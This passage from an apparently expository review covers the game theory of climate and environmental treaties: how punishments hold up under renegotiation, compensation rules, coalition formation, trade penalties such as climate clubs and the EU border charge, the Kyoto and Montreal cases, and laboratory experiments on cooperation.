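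For example, the ten states could each restrain themselves by only 15 per cent, which would give each of them 0.975 per period. After a breach, the violator would restrain itself fully for one period while the other nine did not restrain themselves. Each of the nine would then get 1, slightly more than under the agreement, so none would want to cancel the punishment. This arrangement needs a discount factor of only about 0.72, but it gives up most of the 6.5 per period that each state would get from full restraint. Milder punishments would allow somewhat stricter limits, though not full restraint if all nine punishers must be willing to carry them out.

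Another solution is to divide the states into separate agreements. Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, compare two regional treaties with a global one, using the weak test. Only the other members of a violator's own treaty punish it, so two treaties can hold twice as many countries as one. With b = 1 and c = 3.5, each region can have four members, and if one cheats, the other three punish it, provided the discount factor is at least 0.833.

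In a world of 20 states, a second treaty of this kind would benefit everyone. With a single four-state treaty, the members get 0.5 each and the sixteen outsiders get 4 each. With two treaties, all eight members get 4.5 each and the remaining twelve states get 8 each. The four states that form the second treaty therefore gain 0.5 each by giving up free riding. A second treaty works for the same reason as limiting the number of punishers. A punishment in one region harms the members of the other treaty, but they have no say in it.

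The multiple-coalitions paper extends this idea to any number of treaties, in a model where states choose how much to cut and the cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount. Groups of two or three states can hold together whenever δ is at least 1/2. States may differ in their costs and benefits, provided that each group contains only one type. But each group considers only the benefit to its own members. With 21 identical states in seven groups of three, each state cuts three times as much as it would alone, while the best level for all of them is 21 times as much. The seven groups together achieve 19 per cent of the possible gain.

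### Does full participation require weak limits?

Asheim and Holtsmark show that states don't have to choose between deep cuts by a few countries and shallow cuts by many. If those were the only options, the outlook for any global restraint would be poor. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) proves that an efficient agreement among all countries can always be weakly renegotiation-proof if the discount factor is high enough. In the paper's model, states can choose any level of emissions, not just whether to cut.

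How high the discount factor must be depends on the number of states. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs q²/2. A state on its own would cut 1 unit, while the best level for the group is N units each. A state that falls back to 1 unit while the others cut N gains (N − 1)²/2. If m others respond by falling back to 1 unit for a single period, the violator loses m(N − 1), and the punishers are willing as long as m is no more than (N + 1)/2. This gives the following thresholds:

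| States | Punishers | Threshold discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 199 | 100 | 0.99 |

The figure for three states matches the published result for small groups. The other figures would change somewhat with a different choice of punishment, but the best level of cuts clearly becomes more demanding as more states join, and the temptation to abandon it grows. If states value each year at 0.95 of the year before, about 40 of them could sustain the best cuts by responding to a breach within a year. A group of 199 would have to respond within about ten weeks.

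In the earlier ten-state game, the threshold stayed at 0.833 however many states joined, because the cost of restraint was fixed. Full participation is therefore easier to defend when each state's limit stays the same as membership grows. If the limit becomes stricter as the group grows, the states need to be more patient or respond more quickly.

### Compensation instead of suspension

All these punishments suspend part of the restraint, which wastes some of its benefit and gives somebody a reason to cancel. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, avoid this by keeping the total fixed and changing only who provides it. They call their rule Linear Compensation. Each state starts with a target, and after every period the rule sets its obligation for the next one:

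new obligation = target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall),

where α is a fixed factor and a state that does more than it must counts as having no shortfall.

Suppose five states each have a target of 10 units of emissions cuts, δ is 0.9 and α is 1.2. One state delivers only 5 units, so the average shortfall is 1. In the next period, it owes 10 + 1.2 × (5 − 1) = 14.8 units, and the others owe 8.8 each. The total is still 50. If the violator delivers its 14.8 units, everyone returns to 10.

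When 50 is the best possible total, no alternative plan can make all five states better off, because any plan that helps the violator must leave another state worse off. The four compliant states also do better than usual during the punishment, so they do not want to forgive the violator. The rule therefore passes both the weak test and the strong one.

The punishment must also make cheating unprofitable. The violator saves the cost of 5 units but loses its share of the benefit they would have brought, which is worth at least a fifth of that cost, so it gains at most the cost of 4 units. It then owes an extra 4.8 units next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are equivalent to 4.32 units today, so the violator loses more than it gains.

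An earlier version of the paper, *Keeping climate in check*, gives the general condition. Let n be the number of states, γ the average cost of a unit at the target, and β_G the benefit that a group G of states gets from one more unit. Then no group can gain by falling short if

α ≥ (n/γδ) × the largest value of (γ − β_G)/(n − |G|),

where |G| is the number of states in the group and the largest value is taken over all possible groups. If all states benefit equally, an α of at least 1/δ is enough.

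This works at any discount factor because impatient states can choose a larger α. At δ = 0.5, α would be 2, and the violator in the example would owe 18 units. The rule also punishes small or accidental shortfalls mildly.

But the result rests on strong assumptions. States must know the best total and, after every period, see what each of them contributed. An extra unit must cost every state the same, which an efficient market in emissions permits would ensure. And in principle there can be no limit on what a state may owe. If one of the five states delivered 5 units every period, the other four would gradually reduce their own cuts until, by the eleventh period, they owed nothing. After that, under the rule, they would emit more than if there had never been an agreement. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme obligations could cause problems in practice, and when they limit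 the obligations, the discount factor matters again.

The rule suits a restraint that states can divide and trade. It cannot work where each state either keeps a limit or breaks it, because one state then cannot do more to make up for others doing a little less.

### Breaches by several states at once

Most punishments in this literature deter a state that cheats alone. In the ten-state game, states that cheat together each gain 1.5 if there are two of them and 0.5 if there are three, but lose if there are four. The rule in the multiple-coalitions paper prescribes penance for a sole violator, so a pair could cheat unpunished if states read it literally. A simple fix is to make both violators do penance while three other states suspend their restraint. Each violator then loses 3, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter them.

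Ali and Liu (2026) study the general problem in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, looking for arrangements in which no group of any size can profit by departing from the plan at any point, including in the middle of a punishment. Grim trigger usually fails this test because it treats all players alike, which gives them all the same interest in abandoning the punishment together. A punishment that treats members of a group differently can leave some of them unwilling to join in abandoning it.

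An example with three people who choose roommates each month illustrates this. Ann and Bella share a room, which is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bella, while Carol, left out, gets 1. Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together, since Bella would get 3 and Carol 2. If they do, the plan pairs Ann with Carol from the next month on, which leaves Carol better off than before but gives Bella only 1. Bella therefore refuses to move if 3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2, that is, if δ is at least 1/2, so the threat of punishing her alone is enough to prevent the move.

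Secret payments can undermine threats of punishment. If payments are visible, the plan can punish those who make or accept them. If they are hidden, the members of a group can share their gains and losses until their interests coincide, and no threat can then divide them. Likewise, if bystanders pay three punishers to call off a penance, an agreement could penalise the payment only if it is made openly.

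In Ali and Liu's model, groups can depart from the plan but cannot change what everyone expects to happen afterwards, whereas states that renegotiate replace the plan itself. An arrangement that withstands departures by groups may therefore not withstand renegotiation, and vice versa. Linear Compensation withstands both under its assumptions, since no group can gain by falling short and the states as a whole cannot gain by changing the rule.

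### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries emissions targets for 2008 to 2012. Under compliance rules adopted in 2001, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. In the five-state example, a state that fell short by 5 units would owe 16.5 units in the next period, while the others would still owe 10 each.

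The multiplier was not obviously too small. The periods were five years long, and a state that values each year at 0.95 of the year before has a δ of about 0.774 over five years. Linear Compensation would then require a factor of at least 1.29 if all states benefited equally. Heitzig and colleagues object instead that nobody else's obligation falls, so the total rises from 50 to 56.5. If 50 was the best total, all five states could gain by agreeing to return to it and sharing the savings, which gives them a reason to cancel the penalty. A country that never makes up its shortfall also escapes the penalty, because the rule only adds to an obligation it is already not meeting.

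The first objection depends on the original targets being right. If they were too weak, as many people thought Kyoto's were, extra cuts would have brought the total closer to the best level, and the other states would have had less reason to waive them.

Canada avoided the penalty more simply, by leaving the protocol. Its emissions were well above its target when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, shortly before the first period ended, so Canada never had to make up its shortfall. The penalty worked by adding to a country's next target, so it could not affect a country that would not have one. The penalty may not have been the reason Canada left. The Canadian government had long criticised the protocol, partly because it bound neither the United States, which never ratified it, nor China, which had no target.

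Barrett anticipated this weakness. The most harm a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. The reverse does not hold, because a state that is free to leave can escape a penalty for cheating. He pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto had no way to deter countries from staying out. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* likewise calls for strong enforcement of both participation and compliance.

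Canada's exit was unusual, and states generally comply with the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes took this as evidence that compliance does not depend on sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett addresses the dispute by assuming that every member always complies. With b = 1 and c = 3.5, a treaty still attracts only four of the ten states, no more than it does without that assumption. Each of the four has reason to stay, because if it left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other three. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out.

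*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) models binding agreements and reaches a very different result. States can sign agreements that include earlier ones, as when two regional carbon markets link up. Signatories cannot cheat, though they can end the agreement. Heitzig proves that once an agreement covering everyone has formed, it lasts at every discount factor, even if any single member may end it. Roughly, a state that expected to do better by ending the agreement would not have signed it.

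The difficulty is getting everyone to sign. Heitzig shows that all the states will sign if there are only three of them, if the discount factor is low (they give little weight to the future), or if dividing the gains matters less to them than achieving them. In other cases, they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever, although he has not settled whether they would. Patience can make agreement harder here because patient states lose less by holding out for a better share, whereas in repeated games without enforcement it makes cooperation possible.

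In Barrett's model, a treaty survives a withdrawal if enough members remain, so a state can leave a large treaty and still benefit from it. In Heitzig's, any withdrawal ends the agreement for everyone, so the state that leaves loses the benefit too. Heitzig's model also lets states make unlimited payments to one another, so every signatory can receive a share of the gains. As in Barrett's model, the Kyoto Protocol remained in force after Canada withdrew, and Canada continued to share in any benefit from the other members' cuts.

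## Changing the behaviour of states outside the coalition

Members of an agreement cannot threaten to expel a state that never joined. In the ten-state game, the six states outside a four-member treaty do better than its members. The members would gain a good deal if the outsiders also exercised restraint. To encourage this, the members can pay outsiders for restraint, threaten to end their own, or penalise outsiders in another area, such as trade.

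### A coalition that keeps renegotiating

Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study a fixed coalition of "insiders" that bargains without the remaining states. The coalition's only power is to coordinate states' behaviour. When the insiders agree on what should happen next, every state expects it and acts accordingly, provided that no state would gain by doing otherwise. In one of their examples, the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa negotiated an accord in secret and then persuaded most other countries to make pledges under it, although the conference never officially adopted it.

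Each period of the model has four phases:

1. With probability ρ, the insiders get a chance to renegotiate. They only talk, and nothing they say binds them.
2. States may make voluntary transfers to one another.
3. All states choose their actions at the same time, such as how much to cut emissions.
4. States may make a second round of voluntary payments, which can depend on what each of them has just done.

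Every state sees everything that happens.

As a benchmark, suppose the insiders negotiate only once, at the start. Theorem 1 shows that they can then get the highest total payoff that the states can sustain, minus the sum of the outsiders' lowest equilibrium payoffs. They do this by extortion, making each outsider pay them at the outset under the threat that, if it refuses, all the states will switch to the equilibrium that is worst for it.

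Miller and Watson's numerical example has three identical states, two of them insiders with equal bargaining power. Each unit of effort to reduce emissions brings 1 to every state, and an effort of *a* costs the state that makes it a². A state acting alone would choose an effort of 0.5, while the best level for all three is 1.5. Miller and Watson give formulas for the efforts, and the payoffs below follow from their model. If all three states make an effort of 1.5, each gets 2.25. The insiders can punish the outsider most severely by making no effort themselves, which leaves it with 0.25. In the benchmark, sufficiently patient insiders can therefore make the outsider hand over the equivalent of 2 per period.

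### Why renegotiation leaves only immediate payments

The threat in the benchmark has to last. Suppose instead that the insiders renegotiate every period, and that they have promised to punish an outsider for ten years. When they next meet, the outsider's breach does not affect what they can achieve from then on. They will choose the arrangement that is best for them, which is the same one they would have chosen if the outsider had complied. From any renegotiation onwards, an outsider's expected payoff therefore does not depend on anything that happened before (Theorem 3). The same is true if outsiders never make payments at the start of a period, a restriction that rules out extortion, as long as costs and temptations rise with effort in the usual way (Theorem 4).

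Insiders can still punish one another. Their total payoff after a renegotiation is always the same, but its division can vary, so punishing one insider benefits another. The insider that benefits will not agree to cancel the punishment, which is also why a fine paid to other states can be renegotiation-proof. The outsider takes no part in the renegotiation, and no insider has a reason to defend the coalition's promises to it.

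If the coalition renegotiates only occasionally, a threat against an outsider lasts until the next negotiation. The outsider therefore discounts next period's punishment by δ(1 − ρ) rather than δ, where δ is the discount factor and ρ is the chance of renegotiation each period. At δ = 0.95, a permanent punishment that lowers an outsider's payoff by 1 per period has a present value of 19 if the coalition never renegotiates, about 3.2 if the chance of renegotiation is one in five, and zero if renegotiation is certain. A coalition that meets every year to revise its terms thus gives up most of its power to threaten outsiders.

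The remaining option is to pay outsiders within the period. An outsider makes its effort in the third phase, and the insiders pay for it in the fourth, before they can renegotiate. The insiders would rather keep the money, but one that fails to pay can expect the others to punish it later. In effect, the outsider has a one-period contract that the insiders' long-term agreement enforces.

### Who does the work and who gains

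With renegotiation in every period and δ of at least 3/4, each insider in the example makes an effort of 1 and the outsider makes an effort of 1.5. The insiders stop at 1 because they count only the benefit to the two of them. The outsider also benefits from its own effort, so the insiders need to cover only part of its cost and are willing to pay for a higher level. Together they pay it 1 per period, which just offsets what it loses by making an effort of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

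| Arrangement (δ of at least 3/4) | Effort: each insider | Effort: outsider | Payoff: each insider | Payoff: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Insiders cooperate, outsider unpaid | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Insiders pay the outsider each period | 1 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| One negotiation, never reopened | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

The threshold of 3/4 comes from the insiders' limited ability to punish each other. Each insider could gain 0.25 by cutting its own effort, and together they could gain 1 by not paying the outsider, so the punishments must offset a total temptation of 1.5. They are worth 0.5 per period, or 0.5δ/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 1.5 at δ = 3/4. Two-thirds of that punishment is needed to make the payments credible. If the insiders are less patient, they can sustain only a lower level of effort from everyone.

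Miller and Watson report that an outsider contributes more than an otherwise identical insider and that the insider earns more. In the example, the first claim holds at every discount factor above zero, but the second holds only when the states are fairly impatient. At δ = 0.5, each insider gets 1.87 and the outsider gets 1.83. Above δ = 4/7 the outsider earns more, and at δ = 3/4 it gets 2.25 while each insider gets 2. The outsider still free-rides on the insiders' effort, and the payment leaves it exactly as well off as if it had ignored them. The insiders therefore keep the whole gain from paying it, which at δ = 3/4 raises each insider's payoff from 1.5 to 2.

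If the outsider joined and the three split the gains equally, each would make an effort of 1.5 and get a payoff of 2.25. The original insiders would be better off, but the outsider's effort and payoff would be the same as before, so it would be indifferent to joining. Miller and Watson consider charging new members a fee equal to their whole gain from joining, but here that fee would be zero.

These results come from a draft that Miller and Watson mark as preliminary. The draft restricts the climate example for now to renegotiation in every period and leaves open whether a coalition would grow to include everyone. The abstract for a July 2026 conference (Watson and Miller, 2026) repeats both results and still lists the paper as unpublished. The model also treats each period's emissions as a separate problem, whereas greenhouse gases accumulate. The argument about threats depends less on these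 details than the claim about who earns more does.

### Rules that tie an outsider's payoff to the coalition's

A coalition could instead commit to a rule for responding to outsiders. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relation between its own average payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) works out exactly which relations a player can enforce and how high the discount factor must be.

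The emissions game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how it works. Let A stand for the coalition and B for the outsider, with δ at 0.9. A keeps the cap in the first year and in any year after B has kept it. In a year after B has exceeded the cap, A still keeps it with probability 1/9. Then, whatever B does,

2 − A's average payoff = 2 × (2 − B's average payoff),

where the averages are discounted. If B always keeps the cap, both get 2. If B always exceeds it, A gets 0.8 and B gets 1.4. B's average rises steadily from 1.4 to 2 with the share of years in which it keeps the cap, so a government that simply tries to improve its own results will be drawn towards restraint.

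A could also use a harsher rule. It would exceed the cap in the first year, then keep it with probability 8/9 if B kept it the year before, and never if B exceeded it. A's gain above the no-cooperation payoff of 1 is then twice B's, whatever B does. B still does best by keeping the cap every year, but gets only 1.6, while A gets 2.2.

Both rules multiply one side's gain or shortfall by 2. For a general multiple χ above 1, Dimou and McAvoy's formula gives a minimum discount factor in this game of

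(χ + 2)/(2χ + 1).

At χ = 2 the minimum discount factor is 0.8. A can retaliate against a breach only in the following year, when payoffs are discounted, and below 0.8 even certain retaliation is too weak to enforce the intended relation between the two payoffs. The threshold rises to 1 as χ falls to 1, so A cannot guarantee equal payoffs if it discounts the future at all. Grim trigger needs only 0.5 in the same game, but it relies on B seeing that it would not gain from a breach, whereas these rules fix the relation between the payoffs even if B behaves irrationally.

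Dimou and McAvoy prove their results for two players. In their discussion, they extend the results to a coalition by treating all its members as one player and all the outsiders as another. The members then have to act as one, even sharing the random draw that decides whether they forgive a breach. Each member must also follow the rule when it would rather not, which is the problem a coalition of states has to solve to begin with. Under the first rule, for example, A gets 0.8 against an outsider that never keeps the cap, and would get 1 by giving up on it. The theorem therefore shows what a coalition could do if it were committed to the rule, though it may not want to follow it.

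Acting together has an advantage, because a single player can enforce fewer payoff relations as the group grows (*Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, 2014). *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) treats the combined output of an alliance of firms as one move. The alliance can make its members' average payoff equal to that of the firms outside, so outsiders cannot earn more on average than members by exploiting the alliance's restraint. This result concerns payoffs averaged over time without discounting, which is consistent with Dimou and McAvoy's finding that discounting rules out enforced equality in symmetric games.

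### Tariffs on states that stay out

So far the coalition has used only payments and its own restraint. Nordhaus (*Climate Clubs*, 2015) calls a punishment "internal" if it uses only the moves and payoffs of the original game, as grim trigger does. An external penalty changes those payoffs through an unrelated measure, such as a tariff on a country that refuses to protect whales.

Nordhaus thinks internal penalties are too weak to sustain an effective climate agreement. In his basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its share of world output. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the efficient price, and with countries of their actual sizes the average would be about 12 per cent of it. Coalitions improve little on this because only groups of two or three are stable. Larger groups would set higher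 prices, which makes leaving more attractive. The ten equal countries would form five pairs and charge a fifth of the efficient price. Nordhaus accepts that repeated play could in principle do better, but expects renegotiation to prevent this when there are many countries. The proof that patient countries can sustain an efficient agreement with full participation shows that this failure is not inevitable.

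Members of Nordhaus's proposed climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, which they could reach through a tax, tradable permits or both. They would charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, only coalitions with minimal emissions cuts are stable without penalties, while a relatively low tariff brings high participation at target prices of up to $50 per ton.

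In Nordhaus's model, countries would rather pay the tariff than join the club once the carbon price is high enough. Emissions cuts are proportional to the carbon price and their cost rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the price from $25 to $50 makes the cuts four times as expensive, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. Nordhaus describes the club as an idealised blueprint, and the simulations assume that governments maximise national economic welfare.

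A tariff also works better when more states impose it. In the ten-state game, joining always lowers a state's payoff by a net 2.5 per period. If each member imposes a penalty of 0.4 on each outsider, four members can impose only 1.6 on each, which is less than the loss from joining, so nobody joins. Eight members can impose 3.2, so the other two states would rather join.

The treaty can get past the difficult early stage by taking effect only once eight states have ratified it. A state then never loses by ratifying. If fewer than seven others ratify, the treaty doesn't take effect. If exactly seven others ratify, the state's ratification brings the treaty into force and raises its payoff from 0 to 4.5, before subtracting any loss from penalising the remaining two. If eight others ratify, the state gets 5.5 if it ratifies and 4.8 if it stays out.

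### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals combined trade restrictions with a threshold for entry into force. Governments adopted it in September 1987, but it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

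Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of that date. They later had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore stood to lose suppliers and customers as others joined. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

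This record fits the theory but does not show how much the trade restrictions achieved. In 1990, the parties also agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the fund may have mattered as much to them as the threat to their trade. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available. If Barrett is right that the industrial countries would have banned the chemicals anyway, the restrictions were needed mainly to bring in other countries. Barrett's wider review of treaties, as Nordhaus reports it, gives some further support to penalties. Very few treaties on global public goods have led countries to do much more than they would have done alone, and those few include external penalties.

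### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is narrower than a climate club. It charges importers for the emissions from producing imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Suppose the EU price is €80 per tonne of emissions and a foreign steelmaker pays €30 at home. Once the charge applies in full, the importer would owe the remaining €50. The exporting country's government could collect that €50 itself by raising its own carbon price to €80.

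The EU's carbon border charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, but a weaker one than Nordhaus's tariff does. A country that sells the EU little steel or cement has almost nothing to lose, and a larger exporter can reduce what it pays by sending its cleanest output to Europe and the rest elsewhere. The charge protects European producers from competitors that pay less for their emissions, whether or not it changes any other government's policy.

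From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Goods imported since 1 January 2026 are subject to the charge, but under rules adopted in 2025, importers do not start buying the certificates to cover them until February 2027. The charge starts small and rises until 2034 as the EU withdraws free emissions permits from its own producers. Any effect on other governments so far must therefore come mainly from the charges they expect later.

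### The cost to the states that impose penalties

Tariffs raise prices for the importing country's consumers and firms, and the target may retaliate, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose them. The cost is highest when the club is small, because a few members have to penalise many outsiders. In the ten-state game, each member of a four-state club has six outsiders to penalise, compared with two in an eight-state club.

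A penalty that succeeds costs members little, since they stop paying for it once the outsiders join. But this helps only if the outsiders believe that the members would carry it out, and each member would still rather leave the tariff to the others. If one of the eight stopped imposing it, each outsider would face a penalty of 2.8 instead of 3.2, which is still enough to make joining worthwhile. The club therefore has to treat failure to impose the tariff as a breach, for example by charging the tariff to any member that doesn't impose it. This again requires patience, but only from the members.

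A better reply is to choose penalties that cost the members little, which Nordhaus lists among the conditions for a successful club. A large importer may even gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling to it. Members then have no reason to cancel the penalty, but they may profit so much that they prefer to keep the outsider out. In the ten-state game, this would happen if each member earned more than 1 per period from the penalty, because a new member's restraint is worth 1 to each of them. Retaliation could also wipe out the gain, and a uniform tariff on non-members would probably break club members' World Trade Organization commitments.

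The Montreal restrictions avoided much of this difficulty. Members were already giving up the chemicals, so refusing to buy them from outsiders cost little and protected their own manufacturers of substitutes. A carbon tariff on all imports lacks this advantage because members would still want most of the goods they were taxing. Export bans, such as controls on advanced chips, can be more expensive for the states that impose them because their firms lose sales.

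## What laboratory experiments show

The thresholds calculated so far assume that governments work out their own interests correctly and expect other governments to do the same. Nobody can test this on governments, but economists can pay people to play similar games and set the payoffs and the chance of another round. There is a good deal of evidence that people cooperate more when future rounds matter more. There is less evidence on whether they form coalitions and keep to them, and almost none on whether people who lose a vote abide by the result.

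### Cooperation and the chance of another round

In the standard experiment, two people play a prisoners' dilemma for money, and the chance of another round serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and values of δ from 0 to 0.95. Subjects played each repeated game at least seven times under the same conditions, so they could learn from experience.

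Experience mattered a great deal. The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round, for payoffs at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/3.

| Repeated games played, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Players hardly respond to δ at first but respond strongly once they have experience. This probably explains why the first experiments, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, had discouraging results. Their subjects played only one repeated game under each condition, and in the earliest experiment cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent over the same range of δ.

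Theory predicts well where cooperation will fail. By the fifteenth game, only 17 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that, under such conditions, cooperation fell to a low level as subjects gained experience, as it does in games played once.

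The theory is much less good at predicting where cooperation will succeed. When cooperation was an equilibrium, only 53 per cent of experienced players began by cooperating. In one such experiment 86 per cent cooperated, while in another hardly anyone did.

Much of this variation comes from doubt about the other player. The threshold (T − C)/(T − P) assumes that the other side will cooperate, so it leaves out what a state gets if it cooperates with a cheat. In the emissions cap example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the cap can hold at δ = 0.6. But a state that keeps the cap while the other exceeds it gets 0 that year, and would have done better to exceed it from the start. So keeping the cap is worthwhile only if the state is at least two-thirds sure that the other will keep it too. At δ = 0.9, it needs to be only 11 per cent sure. In the experiment where hardly anyone cooperated, players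 lost so much by cooperating with a cheat that they had to be 80 per cent sure the other player would cooperate.

Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or cheat. For the emissions cap, this requires a δ of 2/3 rather than 1/2. When cooperation was risk-dominant, 63 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth game, compared with 20 per cent when it was not. A discount factor just above the theoretical threshold is therefore a poor basis for expecting cooperation, and even risk dominance does not guarantee it.

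This is bad news for the five-state coalition, whose threshold of 0.899 also assumes that every state expects the others to follow the rules. The action fails if one supporter withholds its payment. If five players each independently cooperated 63 per cent of the time, all five would cooperate only about 10 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the experiments involved pairs and a vote might give members more confidence in one another.

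### Coalitions that leave free riders outside

Larger groups also have to decide who will belong to the coalition. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested this with groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each point contributed paid every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in another.

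Before contributing, the players could set up an organisation. Each said whether they were willing to join, and the organisation went ahead only if all the willing players then agreed to it. Members had to contribute all 20 points and shared a running cost of 2 points. Outsiders could contribute nothing and still benefit.

If players care only about their own points, the theory favours the smallest organisation that pays its members, which has three members at a return of 0.4 and two at 0.65. Barrett's small climate treaties rest on the same reasoning. But 83 per cent of the organisations that formed at the lower return included all four players, as did 68 per cent at the higher one. Smaller groups of willing players usually failed to agree. (The payoffs below follow from the rules of the game, if outsiders contribute nothing.)

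| Return per point | Willing players | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | How often they went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 31.5 | none outside | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | none outside | 91% |

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness. A member of a three-person organisation earns more than the 20 points that everyone gets if nobody contributes, but much less than the free rider who stays outside it.

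Fairness may not be the whole explanation, because players lost less by rejecting an organisation than the theory assumes. When none formed, people still contributed an average of 4.2 points at the lower return and 8.5 at the higher, which under the game's rules gave them about 22.5 and 33.6 points. A player who turned down a three-person organisation therefore gave up roughly 1 point at the lower return and 5 at the higher. A two-person organisation would have left its members worse off than having none. Because the group stayed together, a player might also reject an organisation of three now in the hope of getting four later. And because one objection was enough to block an organisation, the group figures overstate how often individuals refused. If each of three players had accepted independently 61 per cent of the time, the group would have gone ahead only 23 per cent of the time.

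The option of forming an organisation more than doubled contributions at the lower return, from 5.0 points in groups without it to 10.6. At the higher return, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results concern only how coalitions form, because members could not break their commitment.

### Choosing the minimum size

Many treaties take effect only when a minimum number of states have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had 72 subjects play 20 rounds in fixed groups of six that voted on this minimum. The most popular number became the minimum, and each player then decided whether to join while seeing the others' decisions as they were made. If enough joined, each member gave up 10 points, and each useful contribution brought every player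 an average of 4.5 points.

In half the groups, each of the six players' contributions brought a benefit. These groups chose a minimum coalition size of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those. In the other groups, only the first three contributions brought any benefit, so the best arrangement was for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. These groups chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the coalition formed in only 28 of those.

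In a coalition of three, each member ended with 13.5 points on average and each outsider with 23.5, compared with 10 if no coalition formed. When all six players joined, everyone ended with 13.5. Requiring all six to join therefore gave members no more points than a coalition of three, and only prevented others from earning more than they did. Groups still chose a minimum of six in 31 rounds.

Groups whose coalition needed every member to join obtained about 80 per cent of the possible gain over having no coalition, while groups whose coalition needed only three members obtained about 32 per cent. A treaty that every state has to join may therefore be easier to bring into force than one under which some states accept restraints while others visibly do not, even if the smaller treaty would be more efficient.

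Some players voted for a minimum but were unwilling to join, which was not a breach because the vote did not oblige them to. In 18 of the 31 rounds in which a three-member coalition failed, the player whose refusal made it impossible had voted for a minimum of three. McEvoy and colleagues explain that someone who dislikes inequality may prefer a three-member coalition to none, as long as the members are other people. The refusals may also have been bargaining, because each player would rather be one of the three outsiders, and the same six would meet again in the next round.

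Other coalition experiments have had mixed results. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined when members had to do everything that would benefit the coalition as a whole. In *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, using a game in which the players differ.

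### Members who can cheat

A coalition also has to hold once it has formed. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, tested whether members would keep their promises to contribute. The players were students in groups of ten, who earned $23 on average. The experimenters reshuffled the groups before each of the 13 rounds, so players could not build reputations or threaten to withhold future cooperation. An inspector took the place of such threats. A member who broke a promise saved 4 experimental dollars but had an 80 per cent chance of paying a fine of 6. The expected fine of 4.8 exceeded the saving, so it should have deterred anyone indifferent to risk.

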